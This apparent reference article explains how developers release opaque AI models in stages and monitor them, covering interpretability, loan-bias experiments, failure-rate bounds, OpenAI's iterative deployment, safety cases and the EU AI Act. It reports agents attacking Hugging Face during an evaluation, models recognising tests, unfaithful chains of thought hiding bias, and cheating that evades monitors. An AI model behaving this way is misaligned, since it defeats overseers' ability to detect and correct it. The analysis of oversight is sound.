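# Deploying AI systems whose internal reasoning cannot be inspected: staged release and monitoring

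## What it means that a model's reasoning cannot be inspected

Companies that develop large AI models offer them to the public without being able to fully explain why a model produces a particular output. They defend this practice mainly by pointing to staged release and monitoring. In a staged release, the developer makes a model available in steps, to more users or with more capabilities, and decides before each step whether to proceed. In monitoring, people or automated systems review what a deployed model does and can raise an alert, stop a session or withdraw access. Developers, regulators, philosophers and researchers disagree about whether these measures can substitute for an explanation, and much of the disagreement is about what exactly nobody can explain.

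### Numbers without reasons

Programmers write ordinary software line by line, so when a banking program rejects a payment, someone can find the line responsible. The developers of a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, instead set up a very large mathematical function full of adjustable numbers, called weights. They then run a training procedure that adjusts the weights repeatedly until the function predicts text well. Nobody chooses the value of any single weight. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys mechanistic interpretability, the research that explains a model's behaviour by its internal computations. It states, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, compares the process to growing a plant, since the developers set the conditions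 and the internal mechanisms emerge.

When someone types a question, the model turns the text into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which adds its own contribution to a running total. Leaving out a rescaling step, the state of the model after layer n is

hₙ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ)

where h₀ stands for the input, each a for the part of a layer that moves information between words, and each m for the part that transforms the information at each word. These intermediate numbers are the activations. The weights stay the same from one question to the next, while the activations are new for every input. From the final state the model computes a probability for each possible next word or fragment of a word.

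A developer can print every term of that sum, because the model's weights and activations can be read as numbers. Such a model is opaque in the sense that people cannot turn those numbers into a full account of why it gave an output. Anthropic acknowledges this about its own models in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), writing that their strategies for solving problems "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

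Models are hard to inspect partly because they are large. Gemma 3 12B, a mid-sized model from Google, has 12 billion weights in 48 layers. A model's individual units, called neurons, also often respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts, so examining them one by one reveals little. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of internal activity that they associate with a recognisable concept. Some link features into attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features influenced one another and contributed to a particular output. An activation probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity to detect one property, such as deception, without showing how that property arose. Many models also write out intermediate reasoning in ordinary language, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act.

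### Secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity

People call a system opaque for different reasons. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a work on AI in medicine, uses Jenna Burrell's 2016 classification of these reasons: intentional secrecy, lack of technical expertise, and complexity, meaning the mismatch between mathematical optimisation in very many dimensions and reasoning on a human scale.

Suppose a bank uses a language model to advise its loan officers, and the model advises refusing an applicant. Three different obstacles could keep the applicant from understanding why. If the bank or its supplier knows something about how the model works and will not disclose it, the obstacle is secrecy. If the bank hands over documentation that a specialist could follow but the applicant cannot, the obstacle is lack of expertise. If the supplier's own engineers can see every number in the model and still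 cannot explain the advice, the obstacle is complexity. A court can address secrecy by ordering disclosure, and the applicant can hire a specialist to supply the expertise, but neither step helps against complexity.

The dispute over deploying opaque models concerns their complexity, and how deep that complexity goes is unsettled. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) distinguishes two degrees of it. In practice, a competent person may fail to understand a model because it has too many weights and connections for anyone to examine. The model will often be opaque in principle too, because it forms its own patterns from data. Barez and colleagues are more hopeful. They regard the limits of present methods as open problems rather than fundamental barriers, though they allow that a model may use concepts for which people have no words. The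 evidence supports little more than the claim that nobody can yet read a model's reasoning.

A company can also use a model's complexity as an excuse for secrecy. In the law review article *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) warn that people often overstate technical opacity, since a company can reveal a good deal about even the least readable algorithm. It can describe the training data and main design choices, and publish error rates for different groups of people. They suspect that decision-makers sometimes claim to need secrecy in order to hide bias or inefficiency. So the bank may be right that nobody knows why the model advised against this applicant, and still be withholding facts that would help her contest the decision.

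### One refused loan, three questions

The applicant wants to know why the model produced this output. A regulator is more likely to ask how the model behaves over thousands of applications. The bank's risk officer has to find out whether a given safeguard works. Answering one of these questions may not answer the other two.

General behaviour is the easiest to study because it doesn't require looking inside the model. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) is a preliminary paper by two Bank of England staff writing in their own names. They gave Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. The applications in each pair differed only in the applicant's name, with one name more common among Black Americans and the other more common among White Americans. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with White-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated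 names. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large most of the time (p = 0.83).

For a regulator, that is a reassuring result about this model under these conditions, but it doesn't explain why the model turned down any particular applicant. In 22 of the 1,500 pairs the decision changed with the name, 12 times in favour of the White-associated name and 10 times in favour of the Black-associated one. These applications were probably borderline, and swapping two names from the same group might have changed the decision on some of them too. Even so, the nearly equal averages don't show that the refused applicant in each of these pairs would have been accepted under the other name.

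A model's stated reasons may leave out factors that influenced its decision. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven models on synthetic loan applications and compared the factors that changed each decision with the reasons given in the chain of thought. In one example, adding a sentence about the applicant's religion reversed the decision of Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, although the finances stayed the same. In one version, the chain of thought described the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, while in the other it said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither version cited religion as a factor. Across 2,500 inputs, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. The effect is small, and some variations may have differed in more than religion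 because another AI model wrote them. Still, it is reason enough to treat the chain of thought as the paper does, as another output to monitor rather than a record of the computation.

*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) takes a similar precaution. It treats the short justifications that models give for their credit predictions as unverified claims, and checks them against SHAP, a method that estimates how much each item in an application moved the prediction. This only partly answers the applicant's question because, as Barez and colleagues point out, methods of this type identify which inputs mattered but not how the model used them. Different methods can also give substantially different explanations of the same prediction.

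A safeguard can work as described even if nobody can inspect the model's reasoning. Suppose the bank has a reviewer read every chain of thought and send back any advice that rests on religion. Among the decisions that flipped with religion in the experiment with Claude Sonnet 4, the reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of responses, so the reviewer would have missed most of them. Suppose instead that the bank's software deletes names and religious affiliations before the model receives the application. Anyone can verify that the fields are gone without knowing how the model works. The model might still pick up the same information from an address or a turn of phrase, and the applicant still does not learn why it advised refusal.

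Developers usually rely on training to prevent discrimination, and here examining the model's internals revealed something that the approval rates had not. Tripathy and Buckmann measured the average difference between Gemma's activations for the two groups of names. It grew from close to zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, still only around 1% of the size of the activations, and then fell to about 8 in the final layer. The researchers took 32 approved applications with White-associated names and added an amplified copy of the difference in the middle layers. Nearly all the approvals became refusals. Making the opposite change to refused applications with Black-associated names had little effect. Training seems to have suppressed the influence of race on the decision without removing information about race from the model, and certain changes to the model's instructions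 were enough to open a gap between the groups.

It is debatable how much this should worry a bank. Loan officers do not amplify activations, and the pattern varied between models. The lopsidedness ran in the opposite direction in Qwen2.5 14B, and the procedure did not reliably flip decisions in Llama 3.1 8B. But the finding does show that equal approval rates in a standard test are weak evidence that the safeguard will hold when conditions change. It does not explain any single refusal. The two researchers searched for specific features that would account for the difference and found none related to race.

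A better explanation would not by itself answer the risk officer's question. Barez and colleagues note that even after researchers identify an internal mechanism and confirm, by intervening on it, that it causes a behaviour, they may be unable to control that behaviour reliably. Behavioural tests are limited too, because they can confirm that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one.

### What each stage of a release allows

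In a staged release, developers face these questions over time. The term dates from 2019, when OpenAI published GPT-2 in stages, beginning with smaller versions. It now refers more loosely to giving narrow access before wide access. The usual stages differ in how much the developer can observe and how much of the release it can undo.

| Stage | Who uses the model | What the developer can observe | What the developer can undo |
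|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxed research | Researchers, on test tasks in an isolated environment | Every input, output and activation, but only on tasks that somebody thought to set | Nearly everything, as long as the isolation holds; it can retrain or delete the model |
| Internal deployment | The developer's own staff, for real work, before or without public release | Real tasks, with full logs | It can switch the model off, but has to find and repair whatever the model changed in company systems |
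| Limited preview | Selected outside organisations | Use in unfamiliar settings, through logs and the partners' reports | It can withdraw access; decisions that partners have already taken stand |
| General availability | Anyone who signs up, through an app or a programming interface | Use on a scale that only automated monitoring can cover | It can block accounts, add filters or withdraw the model, but cannot recall outputs |
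| Release of weights | Anyone who downloads the files | Only what users choose to publish or report | Almost nothing, since copies stay in circulation |

Few models pass through all five. Many developers never release weights, and others release them on the first day. Up to general availability, each step gives the developer more evidence about real use but leaves it less able to undo what has happened. A mistaken loan refusal in a sandbox harms nobody. During a limited preview at one bank, the developer can cut off access within minutes of noticing a problem, but by then some applicants may have lost the house they wanted to buy.

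Releasing a model's weights gives outsiders the best view of the model but leaves the developer with the least control over it. Tripathy and Buckmann could examine Gemma's activations only because Google had published the weights. For the same reason, they could retrain the model to discriminate, using less than a dollar's worth of computing.

Developers mostly learn from staged release how a model behaves in general and how well its safeguards withstand use. After general release, they know no more about why the model advised refusing a particular applicant than they did during sandbox testing, and people disagree about whether that should delay a release. Many developers and some regulators hold that testing, staged release and monitoring can justify using an opaque model without an explanation of its individual outputs. Others argue that human decision-makers are just as opaque, so demanding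 explanations only from machines is a double standard. A third group holds that developers should understand how a model arrives at its outputs before they deploy it where mistakes could do serious harm.

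## Why developers release in stages and monitor

Developers who release opaque models argue that laboratory tests cannot reveal everything people will do with a model. They also argue that opening a model to a few users at first limits the harm while evidence builds up, and that experience with each model helps them make the next one safer. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has made similar arguments since 2019 and now calls the practice iterative deployment. The term covers both the staged release of one model and the release of a series of increasingly capable models, with safeguards revised after each. The difference matters because experience with a model in use is a better guide to that model than to its successor.

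### From GPT-2 to the API

GPT-2 could write a few coherent paragraphs before it drifted into non sequiturs. OpenAI worried that people might use it for purposes such as phishing emails, so in February 2019 it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million weights. It published versions with 355 million weights in May and 774 million in August, then the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. In a comment to the US government on open model weights, OpenAI (2024) quoted its original aim of giving people time to assess the models, discuss what they meant for society and evaluate the impact after each stage. OpenAI felt confident enough to publish the full model after it observed no significant misuse of the earlier versions.

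That evidence was fairly thin. Each version was a different model, so experience with the 355-million-parameter version could only suggest how people would use the 1.5-billion-parameter one. OpenAI could also see little of how people used the weights it had published, and if it had found serious misuse, it could only have held back the larger versions.

OpenAI took a different route in 2020 with GPT-3, a much more capable model. It kept the weights private and sold access through an API, which lets customers' software send text to a model running on the developer's machines. OpenAI said that the income would pay for its research, and that it was safer to start with narrow access it could adjust because it could not predict what people would build. GPT-3 began as a private beta, and the API let OpenAI see how customers used the model and revoke their access.

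OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) is its fullest early account of what it learned from deploying language models. The company had prepared for political disinformation and malware. It detected and stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3, but many of them were doing things it had not expected, or had not expected to be so common, such as promoting dubious medical products or role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI had also capped the length of the text that customers could generate, because past influence operations had involved long misleading articles. A pilot with longer outputs showed that the cap had little effect on policy violations, and the company came to think that short posts might be the greater risk. It also found that academic benchmarks often missed the problems it saw in practice, for example because they used multiple-choice questions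 when real users ask for free text.

These are real discoveries, and a laboratory probably would not have made all of them. But they come from OpenAI's account of its own product, which gives no figures for how often misuse occurred or how much went undetected.

By 2023, OpenAI had made it a principle to learn from real use, which it considered necessary for making later systems safer. *Our approach to AI safety* says that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", because however much the company tests a model, it cannot predict all the useful things people will do with it or all the ways they will abuse it. It adds that people take part in the debate about AI more effectively once they have used the tools themselves.

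Some critics agree that testers will miss things. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a 2023 commentary, argues that no small team of testers, however skilled, can draw out everything that the internet will draw out of a model after release. But it concludes, more cautiously than OpenAI, that developers should assume others can get further than the testers did and set lower danger thresholds to allow for it.

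In early accounts, tests fell short because users were inventive. More recently, the models themselves have made testing harder. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) says that nobody can put a model in every situation it might meet, so evaluations are only proxies for its behaviour. A model's recognition that it is being tested, called evaluation awareness, may change how it behaves, and a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial. This strengthens the case for gathering evidence from real use, but it also makes the tests that developers use to decide whether to begin a release less reliable.

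### The "continuous" path and the dispute over GPT-2

In early 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gave a more theoretical defence of iterative deployment. It concerns the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can perform any cognitive task at least as well as a person. OpenAI wrote that it used to imagine AGI as a sudden moment when AI systems would go from toy problems to changing the world. If that were right, today's models would teach developers little about the decisive one, and developers could only practise by treating weak models with more caution than their abilities seemed to call for. OpenAI now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, each system resembles the next, so lessons carry over and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

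OpenAI gave GPT-2 as its example of the older way of thinking. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, who is listed first on the 2022 account, had been closely involved in that release and publicly objected. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that Brundage called the launch "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step. He said none of the caution came from thinking that AGI would arrive suddenly. He was more worried that the new version of events seemed to set up a burden of proof for later decisions, under which concerns count as alarmist and a company keeps releasing models unless it has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

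OpenAI's own documents support Brundage's account of the history. In 2019, OpenAI said the purpose of the staged release was to evaluate impacts after each stage, and it quoted that statement again in 2024. It now presents the same reasoning as the alternative to what it did with GPT-2. It is harder to say whether the caution was excessive. OpenAI saw no significant misuse, but it held back the larger versions to find that out. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) pointed out in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that critics in 2019 had demanded the full model at once, when nobody knew what effect it would have. He thinks the concerns look silly only in hindsight.

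Mowshowitz agrees that releasing current models step by step is helpful on balance, given proper precautions, but he denies that progress is as continuous as the argument requires. He thinks several OpenAI systems, including GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1, were plausibly jumps that opened up new kinds of use. He most fears jumps at which existing safeguards stop working. These may well also increase the damage a failure can do, since greater capability could cause both. He therefore considers iterative deployment worthwhile only if developers use it partly to find out when to stop. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, similarly told Nolan that the method works best with frequent releases and small changes between them, and that OpenAI's next system might differ a great deal from its last.

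OpenAI had partly conceded this in the same 2025 document, calling lessons from earlier models and other training methods "useful but not definitive" for future ones. By the end of 2026 it had gone further. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, for shared capability thresholds. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models crossed each one. OpenAI wants the criteria for the first threshold to focus on whether people can monitor the models, because it has found that monitoring gets harder as capabilities grow. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds. It also fits poorly with the idea that each release makes the next one safer, because if a more capable model is harder to monitor,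 a developer may learn something from every release and still know less about the newest model than about the one before.

### What a clean trial can prove

A developer that finishes a limited preview without incident will want to know how much that is worth. Suppose the selected organisations complete n sessions and nobody sees a failure. If each session fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a clean run is

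(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small p the solution is

p ≈ 3/n

If the true rate were higher than this, a clean run would have been less than 5% likely. (This calculation and the figures that follow from it are the author's arithmetic, with invented numbers of sessions.)

After a trial of 10,000 sessions without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. On a service that handles ten million sessions a day, that would be 3,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero.

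The calculation so far assumes that somebody notices every failure. If the monitor catches only a share d of them, a session produces a visible failure with probability pd, and the bound becomes

p ≈ 3/(nd)

When a monitor that catches half of all failures finds none in 10,000 sessions, the service could still produce 6,000 failures a day. Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning revealed 12.4% of the loan decisions that religion had changed, so a reviewer who relied on it could report 10,000 clean sessions, and the service could then produce about 24,000 such failures a day.

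To lower the bound to one failure a day, the developer would need 30 million sessions without a failure, even with a perfect monitor. That is three days of traffic at full scale, and far more than a preview with a few organisations is likely to provide. Rare failures will therefore tend to appear after general release, and they may go unnoticed even then. Developers can use this to argue that laboratory tests and small trials are not enough, and critics to argue that the public will be the first to encounter the rarest failures.

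If the true failure rate is 3 in 10,000, a preview of 10,000 sessions produces about three failures, while a release to everyone, at ten million sessions a day, produces about 3,000 on the first day. If a monitor catches a fraction d of failures and the developer stops at the first one detected, it can expect about 1/d failures by then, however common failures are. That means one failure with a perfect monitor, two if the monitor catches half, and about eight if it catches 12.4%. This holds only if sessions run one after another and the developer reacts immediately. At ten million sessions a day, many more could fail before anyone reads the first alert.

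The size of each step matters too. Suppose a stage is clean and the next is ten times as large. Even with a perfect monitor, the bound allows about 30 failures in the next stage if nobody intervenes. If the next stage is a thousand times as large, as when a developer goes from 10,000 preview sessions to ten million, the bound allows about 3,000. A company may therefore take most of the risk in a single step even if it releases in stages.

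### The conditions the argument needs

Predicting a model's later behaviour from an early release assumes that early users resemble later ones. Developers usually choose preview partners they can identify, and these are unlikely to include people who intend to misuse the model. Honest users differ too, so if a bank tries a model on customers with long credit histories, the results may poorly predict how it treats applicants who have none. Sessions may also not be independent. Ten thousand sessions from a few firms doing similar work contain less information than ten thousand unrelated ones, and once someone shares a way past a safeguard, failures occur in clusters.

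Staged release also depends on failures being visible. A model that causes harm in ways that neither its users nor its monitor can recognise will pass every stage. If a model deletes a customer's files, somebody will probably complain, but an unfair loan refusal looks much like a fair one. The two Bank of England researchers found applications on which the decision changed with the name only because they submitted each one twice, under different names. A working bank sees one version. In 2022 OpenAI acknowledged that it is difficult to classify individual outputs reliably and harder still to measure their social impact.

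Developers can learn from harm after release only if it is limited at first, and some harms can't be kept small. The risks that OpenAI tracks include those whose harm would be instantaneous or impossible to remedy, and *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards against these before deployment. Developers have to rely on testing and safeguards for such harms because the first failure in use could be disastrous. Iterative deployment is better suited to frequent, moderate failures, such as bad advice or spam, where each case does limited damage and developers can find a pattern across many.

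Finally, the developer must be able to withdraw access. In the strongest example from its 2024 comment, OpenAI worked with Microsoft to identify several state-linked groups that were using its models to support cyberattacks, and then disrupted their operations. If the weights had been published, OpenAI noted, the same groups could have run the models on their own hardware. OpenAI has since worked on stopping its models faster. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, it has built a "Control Room" that can stop further output from its research models within 35 seconds of an order. A fast shutdown doesn't help, though, if the company is unwilling to stop a product that customers depend on and competitors could replace.

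### Layers, stage reviews and safety cases

OpenAI's most recent account of its practice is meant to show how it meets these conditions. It followed an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, the company organises its protections into four layers:

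- model alignment, which means training the model to behave as people intend;
- sandboxing, which restricts what the model can reach;
- safeguards that block particular actions or outputs;
- monitoring.

OpenAI moves a new model through research, internal deployment and external deployment, giving it more freedom as the company becomes more confident in how it behaves. At every stage, OpenAI evaluates both the model and its safeguards, and it requires a safety review before the next. During research, when OpenAI is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring, and it trains its most advanced models without live internet access. During internal deployment, staff who use the model for real work may connect it to the internet, code repositories and company systems. Isolation then protects less, so OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on controls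 built into the surrounding system.

Layering safeguards can make up for the weakness of each one. If two safeguards each miss one failure in ten, and their misses are independent, together they miss one in a hundred. But if the same flaw defeats both, they still miss one in ten. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that an incident would require every layer to fail, and compared this approach to those used in aerospace and nuclear power. Engineers in those industries, however, can often inspect two components and check that they do not share a weakness. This is harder with an opaque model, because alignment and monitoring can both depend on the model. OpenAI wrote in November that a model is easier to monitor if it states its intention to cheat in its chain of thought. Poor training could produce a model that cheats and does not state its intention, and both layers would then fail together.

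The reviews are mostly internal. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The people who decide whether to go ahead therefore work for the company that stands to gain. In August 2026, OpenAI was looking to revise the framework, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

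Other developers have committed to similar procedures. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the research organisation METR, compares the safety policies of three leading AI companies. All three policies include evaluations during training, before deployment and after it, and set conditions under which the company would halt development or deployment because its safeguards were inadequate. The companies also say they intend to explore oversight by boards or outside parties. The comparison does not show whether the companies follow these commitments when a launch is at stake.

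A safety case would make such decisions easier to check. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used this method. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes it as one way for developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Because the argument is about the whole system in its setting, a developer can make it without knowing how the model reached any particular output.

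The main claim for the model that advises a bank's loan officers might be that it is safe enough for a three-month trial at one bank. The developer would divide this into smaller claims, for instance that the software removes names and religious affiliations, that an officer reconsiders every refusal, that the bank compares refusal rates between groups each week, and that either party can end the trial within an hour. Each claim would need its own evidence. A run of clean sessions, combined with the bound of 3/(nd) and an estimate of d, could support one of them. A reviewer could then challenge the weak points, perhaps by showing that officers accept the model's advice almost every time. This would be much harder to do if the company gave only a general assurance that it had tested its model thoroughly.

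In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. OpenAI describes the safety case as an "aspirational north star". It doubts that safety cases for AI training can match the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines ask developers to check training data for tasks that reward cheating, keep records that nobody can alter, and set up live monitoring that can pause a run automatically.

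The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and exclude internal and external deployment, so they do not provide the argument needed for a release decision. According to the November account, however, OpenAI has introduced safety cases and requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz was unsure whether the plan would be enough, but thought that fully carrying it out would put the industry far ahead of where it stood.

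### The public as the test group

If some failures appear only in real use, some users will encounter them. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, told Nolan in 2025 that OpenAI's approach amounted to "reckless experimenting on the public", which he said no other industry would be allowed to do. He argued that gradual rollouts may expose people to harmful capabilities before the developer has dealt with them. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University, called the 2025 document an excuse for releasing products without first testing them properly in isolation. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

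OpenAI says that it tests models before release and starts with few users where it can. It argues that withholding a model also has drawbacks, because people lose its benefits and society has less time to adapt before stronger systems arrive. In a 2025 document, it accepted that the risks of some future model might outweigh its benefits, in which case it could keep the model in a secure setting, limit it to trusted users, or release only tools that the model had helped to develop. By November 2026 it could also cite its own restraint, since it had paused training and held back a planned model. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused a model after staff using it internally met failures that the tests had missed, and says the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

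That last example answers Chaudhry better than the general argument does, because the people who encountered the failures worked for the developer. But it is a weaker answer for failures that appear only among millions of users. The reply is also more convincing for someone who opens a ChatGPT account, who has chosen to use the product and can stop, than for a loan applicant, who may not know that the bank is trying out a model and gets nothing in return for what others learn from her being turned down.

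In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI then announced agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The assessors are to get access to models, training data, monitoring systems and staff. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect this. Such outside checks could give the public a better estimate of how many failures the monitors miss. The assessors will report their findings, but under OpenAI's framework its leadership still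 decides whether the evidence is good enough to release a model.

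## What regulators ask for in place of an explanation

OpenAI agreed to let the assessors examine its models, but a regulator can make such checks compulsory. A regulator could also forbid companies to sell a model that nobody can explain. The main rules in the European Union and the United States permit opaque models, and regulators ask instead for other evidence, such as test results, documentation, human oversight, monitoring after release and reports of serious incidents. The law requires reasons mainly when a decision affects one identifiable person, such as an applicant refused a loan by a bank.

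### High-risk systems in the European Union

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets heavy requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. The National Law Review notes that credit assessment is among the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. A bank that buys a finished credit tool is a deployer, but one that uses a general chatbot to judge loan applicants may become the provider, and must then supply the documentation for a model it didn't build.

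*Recital 72* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives the "opacity and complexity" of certain systems as the reason for requiring transparency, and says that deployers should be able to understand how a system works. Recitals explain a law's purpose but create no duties, and the binding text is weaker. *Article 13* (European Commission's consolidated version) requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may become dangerous. The instructions must describe the system's ability to explain its own output only "where applicable".

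Article 13 is better read as allowing models whose reasoning nobody can follow. On this reading, a loan officer interprets the output well enough if she knows what "refuse" means, how often the model is wrong and for which applicants it is least reliable. A strict reader could argue that nobody can interpret such a model's output, so Article 13 rules it out. But Article 13 ties the required degree of transparency to what providers and deployers need to meet their other obligations, and it would be odd to leave a flat ban on opaque models to the words "where applicable". However, CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2025), an issue paper from a Brussels think tank, treats the application of Article 13 as an open question that needs further guidance.

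Regulators also ask for human oversight. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires providers to build and deliver a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, notice when it misbehaves, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account "the interpretation tools and methods available". The Act does not require anyone to develop better methods if the available ones are poor.

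Article 14 also requires that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendations. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing cannot easily deal with a requirement for effective human oversight. An inspector can confirm that a stop button exists, but whether a loan officer would press it depends on her workload, her training and what happens to officers who disagree with the model. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act puts the duty mainly on providers and so does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The bank could measure the problem directly by mixing in some applications with deliberately wrong advice and counting how many its officers reverse. The share they reverse would be their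 detection rate, d in the earlier calculation.

Finally, providers have a legal duty to carry out post-market monitoring, which means collecting and acting on evidence about a product once it is on the market. *Article 72*, in the European Commission's text, requires the provider to follow a written plan and gather data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, to judge whether it still complies with the Act. The legislators' reasons resemble OpenAI's. According to *Recital 155*, in the same text, monitoring lets providers learn from the use of their systems and correct faults in time, and it matters especially for systems that go on learning after release. The recital also calls for reports of serious incidents, which include deaths, damage to infrastructure and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A credit model that discriminated by religion could therefore cause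 a reportable incident, but someone would have to notice the discrimination before it could be reported.

These articles require the provider to know how the system performs, where it fails and who can stop it, but they don't require anyone to know how the model's activations led to its advice.

### Later dates for the high-risk rules

Most of this is not yet in force. The high-risk requirements were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed this to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws. The official reason is that technical standards were late and many national authorities did not yet exist. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* found that only a handful of member states had notified the Commission of their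 contact points for supervision.

The postponement covers Articles 13 and 14 but not Article 72, which is in a different chapter. Providers have therefore formally had to monitor their high-risk systems since August 2026, but the requirements they are supposed to check those systems against do not apply until the end of 2027. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on what a monitoring plan should contain. The Omnibus made the accompanying template voluntary so that companies can fit monitoring to their own organisation. Banks can include the monitoring in the risk procedures they already run under financial law.

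A second provision, the amended Article 111, could matter more to the applicant. It applies the Act to high-risk systems already on the market before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that starts using an opaque credit model in November 2027 could therefore keep it for years without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The rule was presumably written for machines that stay the same for a decade, but developers replace language models every few months, and the Omnibus does not settle whether swapping in a new model under the same product name is a significant change.

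### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, separately from the systems companies build on them. Providers of the most capable models have extra duties, because the Act presumes very large models carry "systemic risk". Since August 2025, these providers have had to evaluate their models, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. They can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, about two months late according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

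The Code's chapter on safety and security sets out a procedure like the developers' own. A company that signs the Code first writes a framework stating which levels of risk it will accept. For each model, it then identifies possible severe harms, always including large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and help with weapons of mass destruction. It tests the model for these, judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable and sends its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. After release, it keeps monitoring the model and updates its assessment.

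The safety measures suggested in the chapter include staged release, in which a company gives vetted users access first and widens it based on post-market monitoring. European regulators have therefore adopted much of the argument that OpenAI made in 2019. The chapter also mentions transparency into a model's chain of thought, but as an emerging technique that a company might use. In its report to the AI Office, the company must describe the model's architecture, training and behaviour and justify the decision to release it, but it doesn't have to explain any of the model's outputs.

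The Commission can check what companies report under the Code. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, have experts evaluate a model directly, order a provider to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Omnibus also put the AI Office in charge of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and companies that refuse an inspection face daily penalties. These powers can make a company disclose what it knows about a model, but they cannot produce an explanation of the model's reasoning if the company doesn't have one.

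### Medical devices that change after approval

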